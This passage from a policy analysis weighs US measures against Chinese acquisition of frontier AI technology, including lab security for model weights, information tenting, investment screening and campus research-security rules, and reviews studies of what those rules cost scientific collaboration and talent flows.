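Anthropic adopted several such measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. But under the company's policy, this standard was not meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, or by sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that handle weights. These are the attackers who matter most for covert acquisition. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's security levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, rising to level 4 for systems that could automate AI research.

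Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network helps protect model weights because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a million megabytes at one byte each. At one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit barely protects documents. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would be roughly 42 megabytes as plain text and take 42 seconds to copy at that speed, and a training recipe would take even less time.

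To protect methods, companies have to limit what each person knows. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss the work only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project. The company also kept some technology on isolated computers, installed fingerprint locks and vetted staff more thoroughly. Tenting is the only internal measure that also reduces what an honest employee can take to a new job. Its drawback is that researchers cannot easily learn from colleagues' experiments on other projects.

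Background checks offer limited protection. An employer can confirm degrees, past jobs and criminal records, but it cannot see intelligence files, and American law generally forbids it to reject people because of their national origin. A check in 2019 would probably have found nothing against Ding, since his known search for work in China began the following year.

Monitoring software flags employee activity that suggests theft, such as large uploads to a personal account. It can catch someone after they have taken a few files instead of a thousand. It does not catch a researcher who photographs a screen or copies figures by hand.

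AI companies also restrict who can use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. The rule closed the loophole of buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But a customer can conceal its owners, and Chinese developers have allegedly used large numbers of fraudulent accounts for distillation.

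### Which measure stops which route

The table rates each measure against five routes. "Partly" means that the measure stops some cases or makes them riskier.

| Measure | Declared investment | Hidden investment | Open hiring | Insider theft | Undisclosed academic ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Disclosure rules | No | No | No | No | Partly |
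| Malign talent programme ban | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Deemed-export licences | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Visa refusals | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bans on joint research | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Background checks | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Splitting up secrets | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Monitoring of copying | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Protection of weights | No | No | No | Weights only | No |
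| Limits on customers by ownership | No | No | No | No | No |

The customer limits stop none of these routes because they are designed to prevent distillation. Investment screening is the only measure that can clearly stop one, since the parties to a declared deal have to wait for a decision.

Governments have almost no measures that stop open hiring. *National Defense Authorization Act Updates* describes a provision in the House's 2025 defence bill that would have barred some Pentagon-funded researchers from later jobs with foreign entities of concern. Congress dropped it, according to Harvard University's *Congress Wraps Up 2025* (2025). The provision would not have covered most frontier AI researchers, because private companies pay for their work.

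### Would a university rule have stopped Linwei Ding?

Ding was working on a commercial product at Google, so he had no federal grant application on which to disclose his second job. For the same reason, neither the ban on malign talent programmes nor the joint-research bans, which govern grant money, would have covered him. He also applied to a talent programme only after he had uploaded the files. The 2020 visa restrictions could not have stopped his entry, because he had moved to the United States about a decade earlier. Google might have needed a licence to show some chip technology to a foreign employee, but such a licence permits access.

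Google might have stopped Ding in the first week by blocking uploads to personal accounts or by using software that examined the text itself, not only the labels he had stripped out. Comparing his badge records with his laptop's location could have exposed his faked attendance.

A university-style disclosure rule would have been more likely to work against Yu Zhou and Li Chen, the couple who took exosome research from a children's hospital in Ohio. Research hospitals depend on federal grants, and federal funders now ask about foreign funding and talent programmes on their grant forms. The couple could have lied on the forms, but a funder or employer would have had a specific question to ask them years before their business was sold.

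### What anyone has measured

No public evaluation shows how many transfers any of the campus rules has prevented. The Pentagon's 80 terminations measure universities' compliance with an order. Judging whether the order protected anything would require knowing what the Chinese partners were learning and whether they could learn it elsewhere. The NIH inquiries show that officials can find undisclosed ties, but not that finding them kept any secrets in the country. To try to fill this gap, the National Academies held a workshop in 2025 on how to assess research-security efforts in higher education, and the Hoover Institution has an NSF-backed project to build data and tools for analysing the risks.

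Investment screening has the best evidence that it works. Paine's comparison of industries suggests that the 2018 reform reduced Chinese venture investment and perhaps the knowledge that flowed with it. AI companies describe their security controls but do not publish how many thefts they have stopped, so outsiders largely have to trust that the controls work. A company that has never detected a theft may have excellent security or poor detection.

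The third premise of the case for tighter controls is that they reduce the flow. The evidence supports this reasonably well for declared investment, but for the other routes the premise rests mainly on how the measures should work in theory.

### Campuses or a few laboratories

Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP wants to extend the controls on campuses. *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the committee's report, rejects the claim that universities can police themselves. It recommends the SIRA Act, closer monitoring of grants after agencies award them, and more frequent suspension of people who break the rules. The committee also released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general, which document undisclosed Chinese posts and payments, in some cases across several grants and institutions. These records are good evidence that disclosure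 rules failed, but not that technology was lost.

Critics reply that campuses hold few secrets. The Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson accepts that some technology needs protection from theft, but calls it "a nonissue" for most university research. He says in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, that Stanford forbids all classified research and most proprietary research on campus. Kivelson works with Chinese colleagues and so has a stake in the matter, but the rule he cites is easy to check. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee took a middle position in 2025, arguing that dropping the SAFE Research Act preserved and strengthened the existing system.

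Proposals to concentrate controls on a few laboratories apply the Corson panel's advice to AI. A handful of companies own the most valuable weights and unpublished methods, so a dollar spent guarding them should protect more than one spent checking thousands of professors' co-authors. The two positions are compatible in principle, and Moolenaar himself co-sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for advanced AI.

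Supporters of campus controls have two better arguments than the volume of secrets. The first is that universities are a natural place to screen future laboratory staff, because many doctoral students go on to those jobs. This is true, but screening someone at 23 reveals little about what they will do at 35, and companies also hire people who never studied in the United States. The second is that published research can still have military uses, and collaborators learn more than readers do. This may justify bans in weapons-related fields, but it is a weaker reason to apply the same ban to every subject that NSF funds.

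Research-security measures focus on campuses partly because the government can attach conditions to university grants. The leading AI companies are privately funded, so influencing them would take a law, a contract or persuasion. For frontier AI, though, the evidence suggests focusing on the companies, since Ding stole from one and they also hold the unpublished methods. Better security there would make a theft like his harder, but it would not have stopped Yao Shunyu from leaving OpenAI for Tencent. American companies that want to keep such researchers still have to give them a reason to stay.

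## What the measures cost open science

The case for tighter controls also requires that they prevent more harm than they cause. The harm they cause is easier to study, because papers, grants and job changes leave public records and a prevented theft does not. Several research teams have used these records to study what happened to scientists after the China Initiative and the NIH inquiries began in 2018.

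The measures lead scientists to avoid starting joint projects, or to drop topics that now seem risky. Some leave the United States or decide not to move there. Universities and researchers spend time on forms and checks. People whom investigators wrongly suspect can lose their savings, their staff or their careers.

Paperwork is probably the smallest of these burdens. In 2022 the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities, estimated that new disclosure rules would cost universities more than $50 million in the first year. The council had no reason to guess low, since its members would have to pay, and its estimate is still only about a thousandth of what the federal government spends on university research each year.

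### Fewer joint papers, and weaker ones

The number of papers that American and Chinese scientists wrote together began to fall in 2019. According to *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022), the drop was sharper than in China's joint work with the European Union. But the drop alone does not show that science suffered, because scientists who stop working together may each do equally good work with someone else.

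*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists at American institutions who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations of its papers fell by about 10%. The decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on Chinese partners, which suggests that the inquiries and the political tension around them were a cause. It was about as large at universities with no publicly known investigation, so the effect extended far beyond the scientists who were accused.

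Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the papers had become worse or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. Their interviews with 12 scientists suggest that at least some of the damage was real. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one of those two had almost entirely closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to Chinese equipment or to a source of good graduate students.

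*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by about 6% and its papers in leading journals by about 9%, although it published almost as many papers as before. Researchers in the first group found new partners, but less accomplished ones.

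The losses were greatest for Chinese researchers whose American partner was usually the last author, who in most laboratory sciences is the senior scientist guiding the work. They published 23% fewer papers in leading journals. This suggests that the Americans had been supplying skill that was hard to replace, as supporters of the restrictions suspected. The result excludes computer science, where author order is a less reliable guide to who led the work, so it may not apply to AI.

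Aghion and colleagues also estimate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had continued. This estimate is much less certain because it assumes that losing each American co-author did as much damage as it did in the group they studied, whose losses came to about 1% of China's output in those journals. They also contradict themselves about American scientists, writing in one place that the policy reduced US output and in another that it does not appear to have affected US researchers. Their data cover only researchers in China, so the study by Jia and colleagues is a better guide to the effects on American scientists.

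### Grants and topics

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the funding and publications of 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues, and of 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year, relative to the second, and moved further from its usual topics. Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution failed, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

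In less sensitive fields, scientists who changed topics lost less funding. Changing topics brought no such benefit to scientists in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, to scientists of Asian descent, or to early-career scientists.

By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The gap was widest in fields such as engineering and computing. But Li and colleagues counted anyone who published nothing for three years as having stopped, so a computer scientist who joined a secretive AI company would be counted the same as one who gave up research.

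The fall in funding could mean that these scientists applied for fewer grants or that reviewers rejected more of their applications. A 2026 experiment makes the second explanation plausible. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports that 7,154 American scientists judged a hypothetical grant proposal that had already passed expert review. The versions they read differed only in whether the foreign partner was in Germany or China. The German version won unconditional support from 48% of its readers, and the Chinese version from 30%. The gap appeared even in environmental science and among Asian American scientists.

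Few of the scientists would have rejected the Chinese project outright. Most wanted safeguards, such as a guarantee that the partner had no military ties, and asking for them is not necessarily prejudice. Still, the result suggests that caution about China has spread to reviewers who are not required to apply it.

### Fear and departures

Scientists also appear to have avoided applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered avoiding them in future, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The survey also found that 61% had thought about leaving the country, although 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

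These numbers probably exaggerate the fear. An advocacy group and several Chinese-American professional associations distributed the survey, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer it, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The 72% they report as not feeling safe as researchers includes 21% who were unsure. A smaller survey at five universities found that 28% had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34% in the larger survey, a figure that includes people who had never held a grant.

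The government has accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that official actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian immigrant researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

Many people who think about leaving never do. To count those who did, Xie and colleagues searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later published only from China. They found 370 such scientists across all fields in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They conclude that the trend accelerated after the China Initiative began.

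Their yearly figures give this conclusion only weak support. Departures were already rising by about 116 a year between 2015 and 2018. At that pace, about 3,880 scientists would have left from 2019 to 2021, and 3,878 did. If the trend since 2010 is the baseline, the excess is about 170 people. China's pandemic border controls may have delayed some moves, so the initiative's effect could be larger. But most of the growth in departures came earlier, while Chinese universities were becoming richer and better.

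### Students who chose another country

The loss of newcomers is probably larger. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined the online CVs of 129,223 people who had started doctorates in science and engineering around the world. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American programme, relative to other students. The effect was stronger among those from the best universities. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Many of the students who stayed away went to other English-speaking countries, and the share who enrolled in China did not rise.

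Flynn and colleagues put the loss at about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students over four years, but this figure is rough. They assume that about 6,900 Chinese students started American doctorates each year before the decline, and 15% of that over four years is only about 4,100. They also had to infer ethnicity from names, and people who post their CVs online tend to publish more than average.

The decline began two years before the China Initiative, so research-security rules cannot have started it. Productivity also fell by 8 to 11% among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, including people the rules were unlikely to affect, such as likely Chinese-Americans and researchers with no professional ties to China. Chinese applications fell most in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to a sense of hostility. If they are right, student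 numbers might change little if a rule were repealed or if a narrow, carefully explained one were added.

Researchers in China also began to cite American papers less. American scientists with Chinese partners presumably had more readers in China to lose, which may explain part of the 10% fall in citations that Jia and colleagues found.

Unlike Aghion and colleagues, Flynn and colleagues found no clear fall in the output of researchers in China. Flynn and colleagues studied researchers who had cited a lot of American work, and their data end in 2019. Aghion and colleagues studied researchers who had written papers with Americans, and followed them until 2021. Losing a co-author probably does more damage than reading fewer American papers, and the damage takes time to show up in publications.

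### How much of the loss the measures caused

These declines were visible by 2019, before the pandemic, which may have deepened them. Comparing American with European partners largely controls for the pandemic's effect, because China's closed borders kept Europeans out too. American co-authors' share of Chinese research output fell from 3.5% in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021, while the European share stayed at 2.4%.

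Visa refusals are unlikely to explain the early fall in student numbers. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found no rise in refusals for Chinese students in those years, and the ban on students with links to military-civil fusion did not begin until 2020. China's growing appeal explains much of the return migration that Xie and colleagues counted, but it does not explain why students chose Britain or Canada over the United States.

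Nobody has separated the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries, the trade war and the political rhetoric of the same years. The studies measure the cost of all of them together, and any single rule may account for only a small part. Newer data will be even harder to interpret because American science now has wider troubles. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed young scientists and found that the share who expected to stay in the United States had dropped by 21 percentage points, a fall too large for measures against China to explain much of it.

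### What AI has to lose

American AI depends heavily on people from China. Slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China than in the United States, according to MacroPolo. When Meta named the first 11 recruits to its new superintelligence laboratory in 2025, seven were born in China, the New York Times reported.

The Carnegie Endowment's study of 100 of these researchers found that most have stayed so far, but fewer Chinese students are arriving to follow them. The Institute of International Education counted about 372,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and 266,000 in 2024–25. These totals cover all subjects and levels, and the number of graduate students fell less, so the supply of AI researchers has probably shrunk by less too.

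Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that a more closed system would need large new investments to replace the work of foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. He sees limited evidence of such spending.

Joint research in AI also appears to be unusually good. In 2024 Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues analysed 5 million AI papers and found that those with authors in both the United States and China had more impact than comparable papers from either country alone. But better scientists may simply be more likely to find partners abroad. In the life-science data of Jia and colleagues, Americans with Chinese co-authors already received more than three times as many citations as the comparison group before the inquiries began.

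The leading AI companies became less open for their own reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Research-security rules for universities did not cause this secrecy, and repealing them would not end it. The rules restrict university research, the part of American AI that still publishes most of its results.

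Company policies can also drive people away. The physicist Yao Shunyu (not the Tencent scientist of the same name) left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, accounted for about 40% of his reasons for leaving. He moved to another American laboratory, but a researcher with an offer from Beijing might have taken it.

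### Lost collaboration as the aim

Some supporters of the measures see the fall in joint research as a success. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that American and Chinese collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, and takes the decline as evidence that policies to prevent China's "exploitation of research in democratic countries" are working. Analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS warn about the damage to American science but accept that reducing China's access may be desirable for security.

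China had more collaboration to lose. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China had American co-authors, while 99,000 researchers in the United States had Chinese ones. A government that cares mainly about its lead over a rival might accept some harm to its own science if the rival's science suffered more. But China's output of leading papers kept rising, so any gain in relative position was small.

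If the aim was to protect sensitive technology, the losses should be concentrated in sensitive fields, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese partners were most likely to stop publishing if they worked in fields close to the strategic competition. But the measures also hurt medical research, and the reluctance to fund Chinese partners extends to environmental science, so at least some of these losses were unintended.

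Another defence of the measures is that China never offered the same openness in return. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that generally favours engagement with Beijing, acknowledges that China pursued scientific cooperation to modernise and narrow its technological gaps. China also bars foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples on their own, and in 2023 its largest academic database cut off many foreign universities from some of its dissertations and conference papers. The economist Britta Glennon, who worked on the study of students and citations, calls the tensions "very much mutual" in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science*.

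The complaint is justified for genetics and official data. It is weaker for AI, where Chinese developers publish methods and weights that American companies use, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs private.

Even where the complaint is fair, the United States does not necessarily gain by closing its own laboratories. An American laboratory can benefit from a Chinese student even if the student benefits more. Retaliation would make sense if it persuaded Beijing to open up, but there is little sign of that so far. A better use of reciprocity would be to make access to a particular project conditional on equal access to its data and equipment. American scientists would then benefit if the partner agreed, and lose only an unequal arrangement if it refused.

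### How many leaks a rule must prevent

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show what the fourth premise requires. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year to administer and drives away 200 researchers a year, each of whom would have added $5 million to the American economy beyond their own pay. The yearly cost is then $1.05 billion. The rule also causes some leaks, because a few of those who leave will join a Chinese laboratory and take what they know with them. If 10% do so, and each takes a twentieth of what a serious leak would reveal, the rule causes the equivalent of one serious leak a year.

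The number of leaks that it must prevent each year is therefore

leaks to prevent = (researchers lost × value of each + administration) ÷ harm per leak + leaks caused

| Harm from one serious leak | To cover lost researchers and administration | To offset leaks the rule causes | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| $500 million | 2.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| $5 billion | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

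The result depends most on the assumed harm from one leak, which could plausibly vary a hundredfold, from a method that rivals would have discovered within weeks to one that gives a hostile military a lasting advantage. The other assumptions have narrower ranges. If good replacements filled half of the lost researchers' places, for example, the middle total would fall from 3.1 to about 2.1. Little research exists to narrow the range for leaks. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2026), in *Science Without Borders?*, note that economists have studied the economic and health benefits of science far more than the security effects of openness and restriction.

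A rule that pushes knowledgeable people towards a rival causes leaks of its own. The last row of the table shows that this rule has to prevent more than one leak a year just to offset them, however damaging each leak is. This limits the argument, often made by supporters of strict rules, that a single leak could be so damaging that almost any sacrifice is justified. As the harm from a leak grows, losing researchers matters less in comparison, but the leaks the rule causes also do more harm.

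Preventing even three serious leaks a year is hard for rules that cover universities in general, because most university research is due for publication anyway. Holden Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, found little evidence that the illegal activity the China Initiative uncovered justified the program's expense (Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*). Undetected leaks may exist, but they would justify such a rule only if there were several a year and the rule stopped them.

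A measure that applies only inside a frontier laboratory is easier to justify. Suppose that splitting up secrets among staff costs $20 million a year and drives away five researchers, that preventing a serious leak is worth $500 million, and that the other assumptions are unchanged. The measure would break even if it prevented one serious leak about every nine years. That is a realistic goal, given that Linwei Ding's copying at Google went unnoticed for more than a year.
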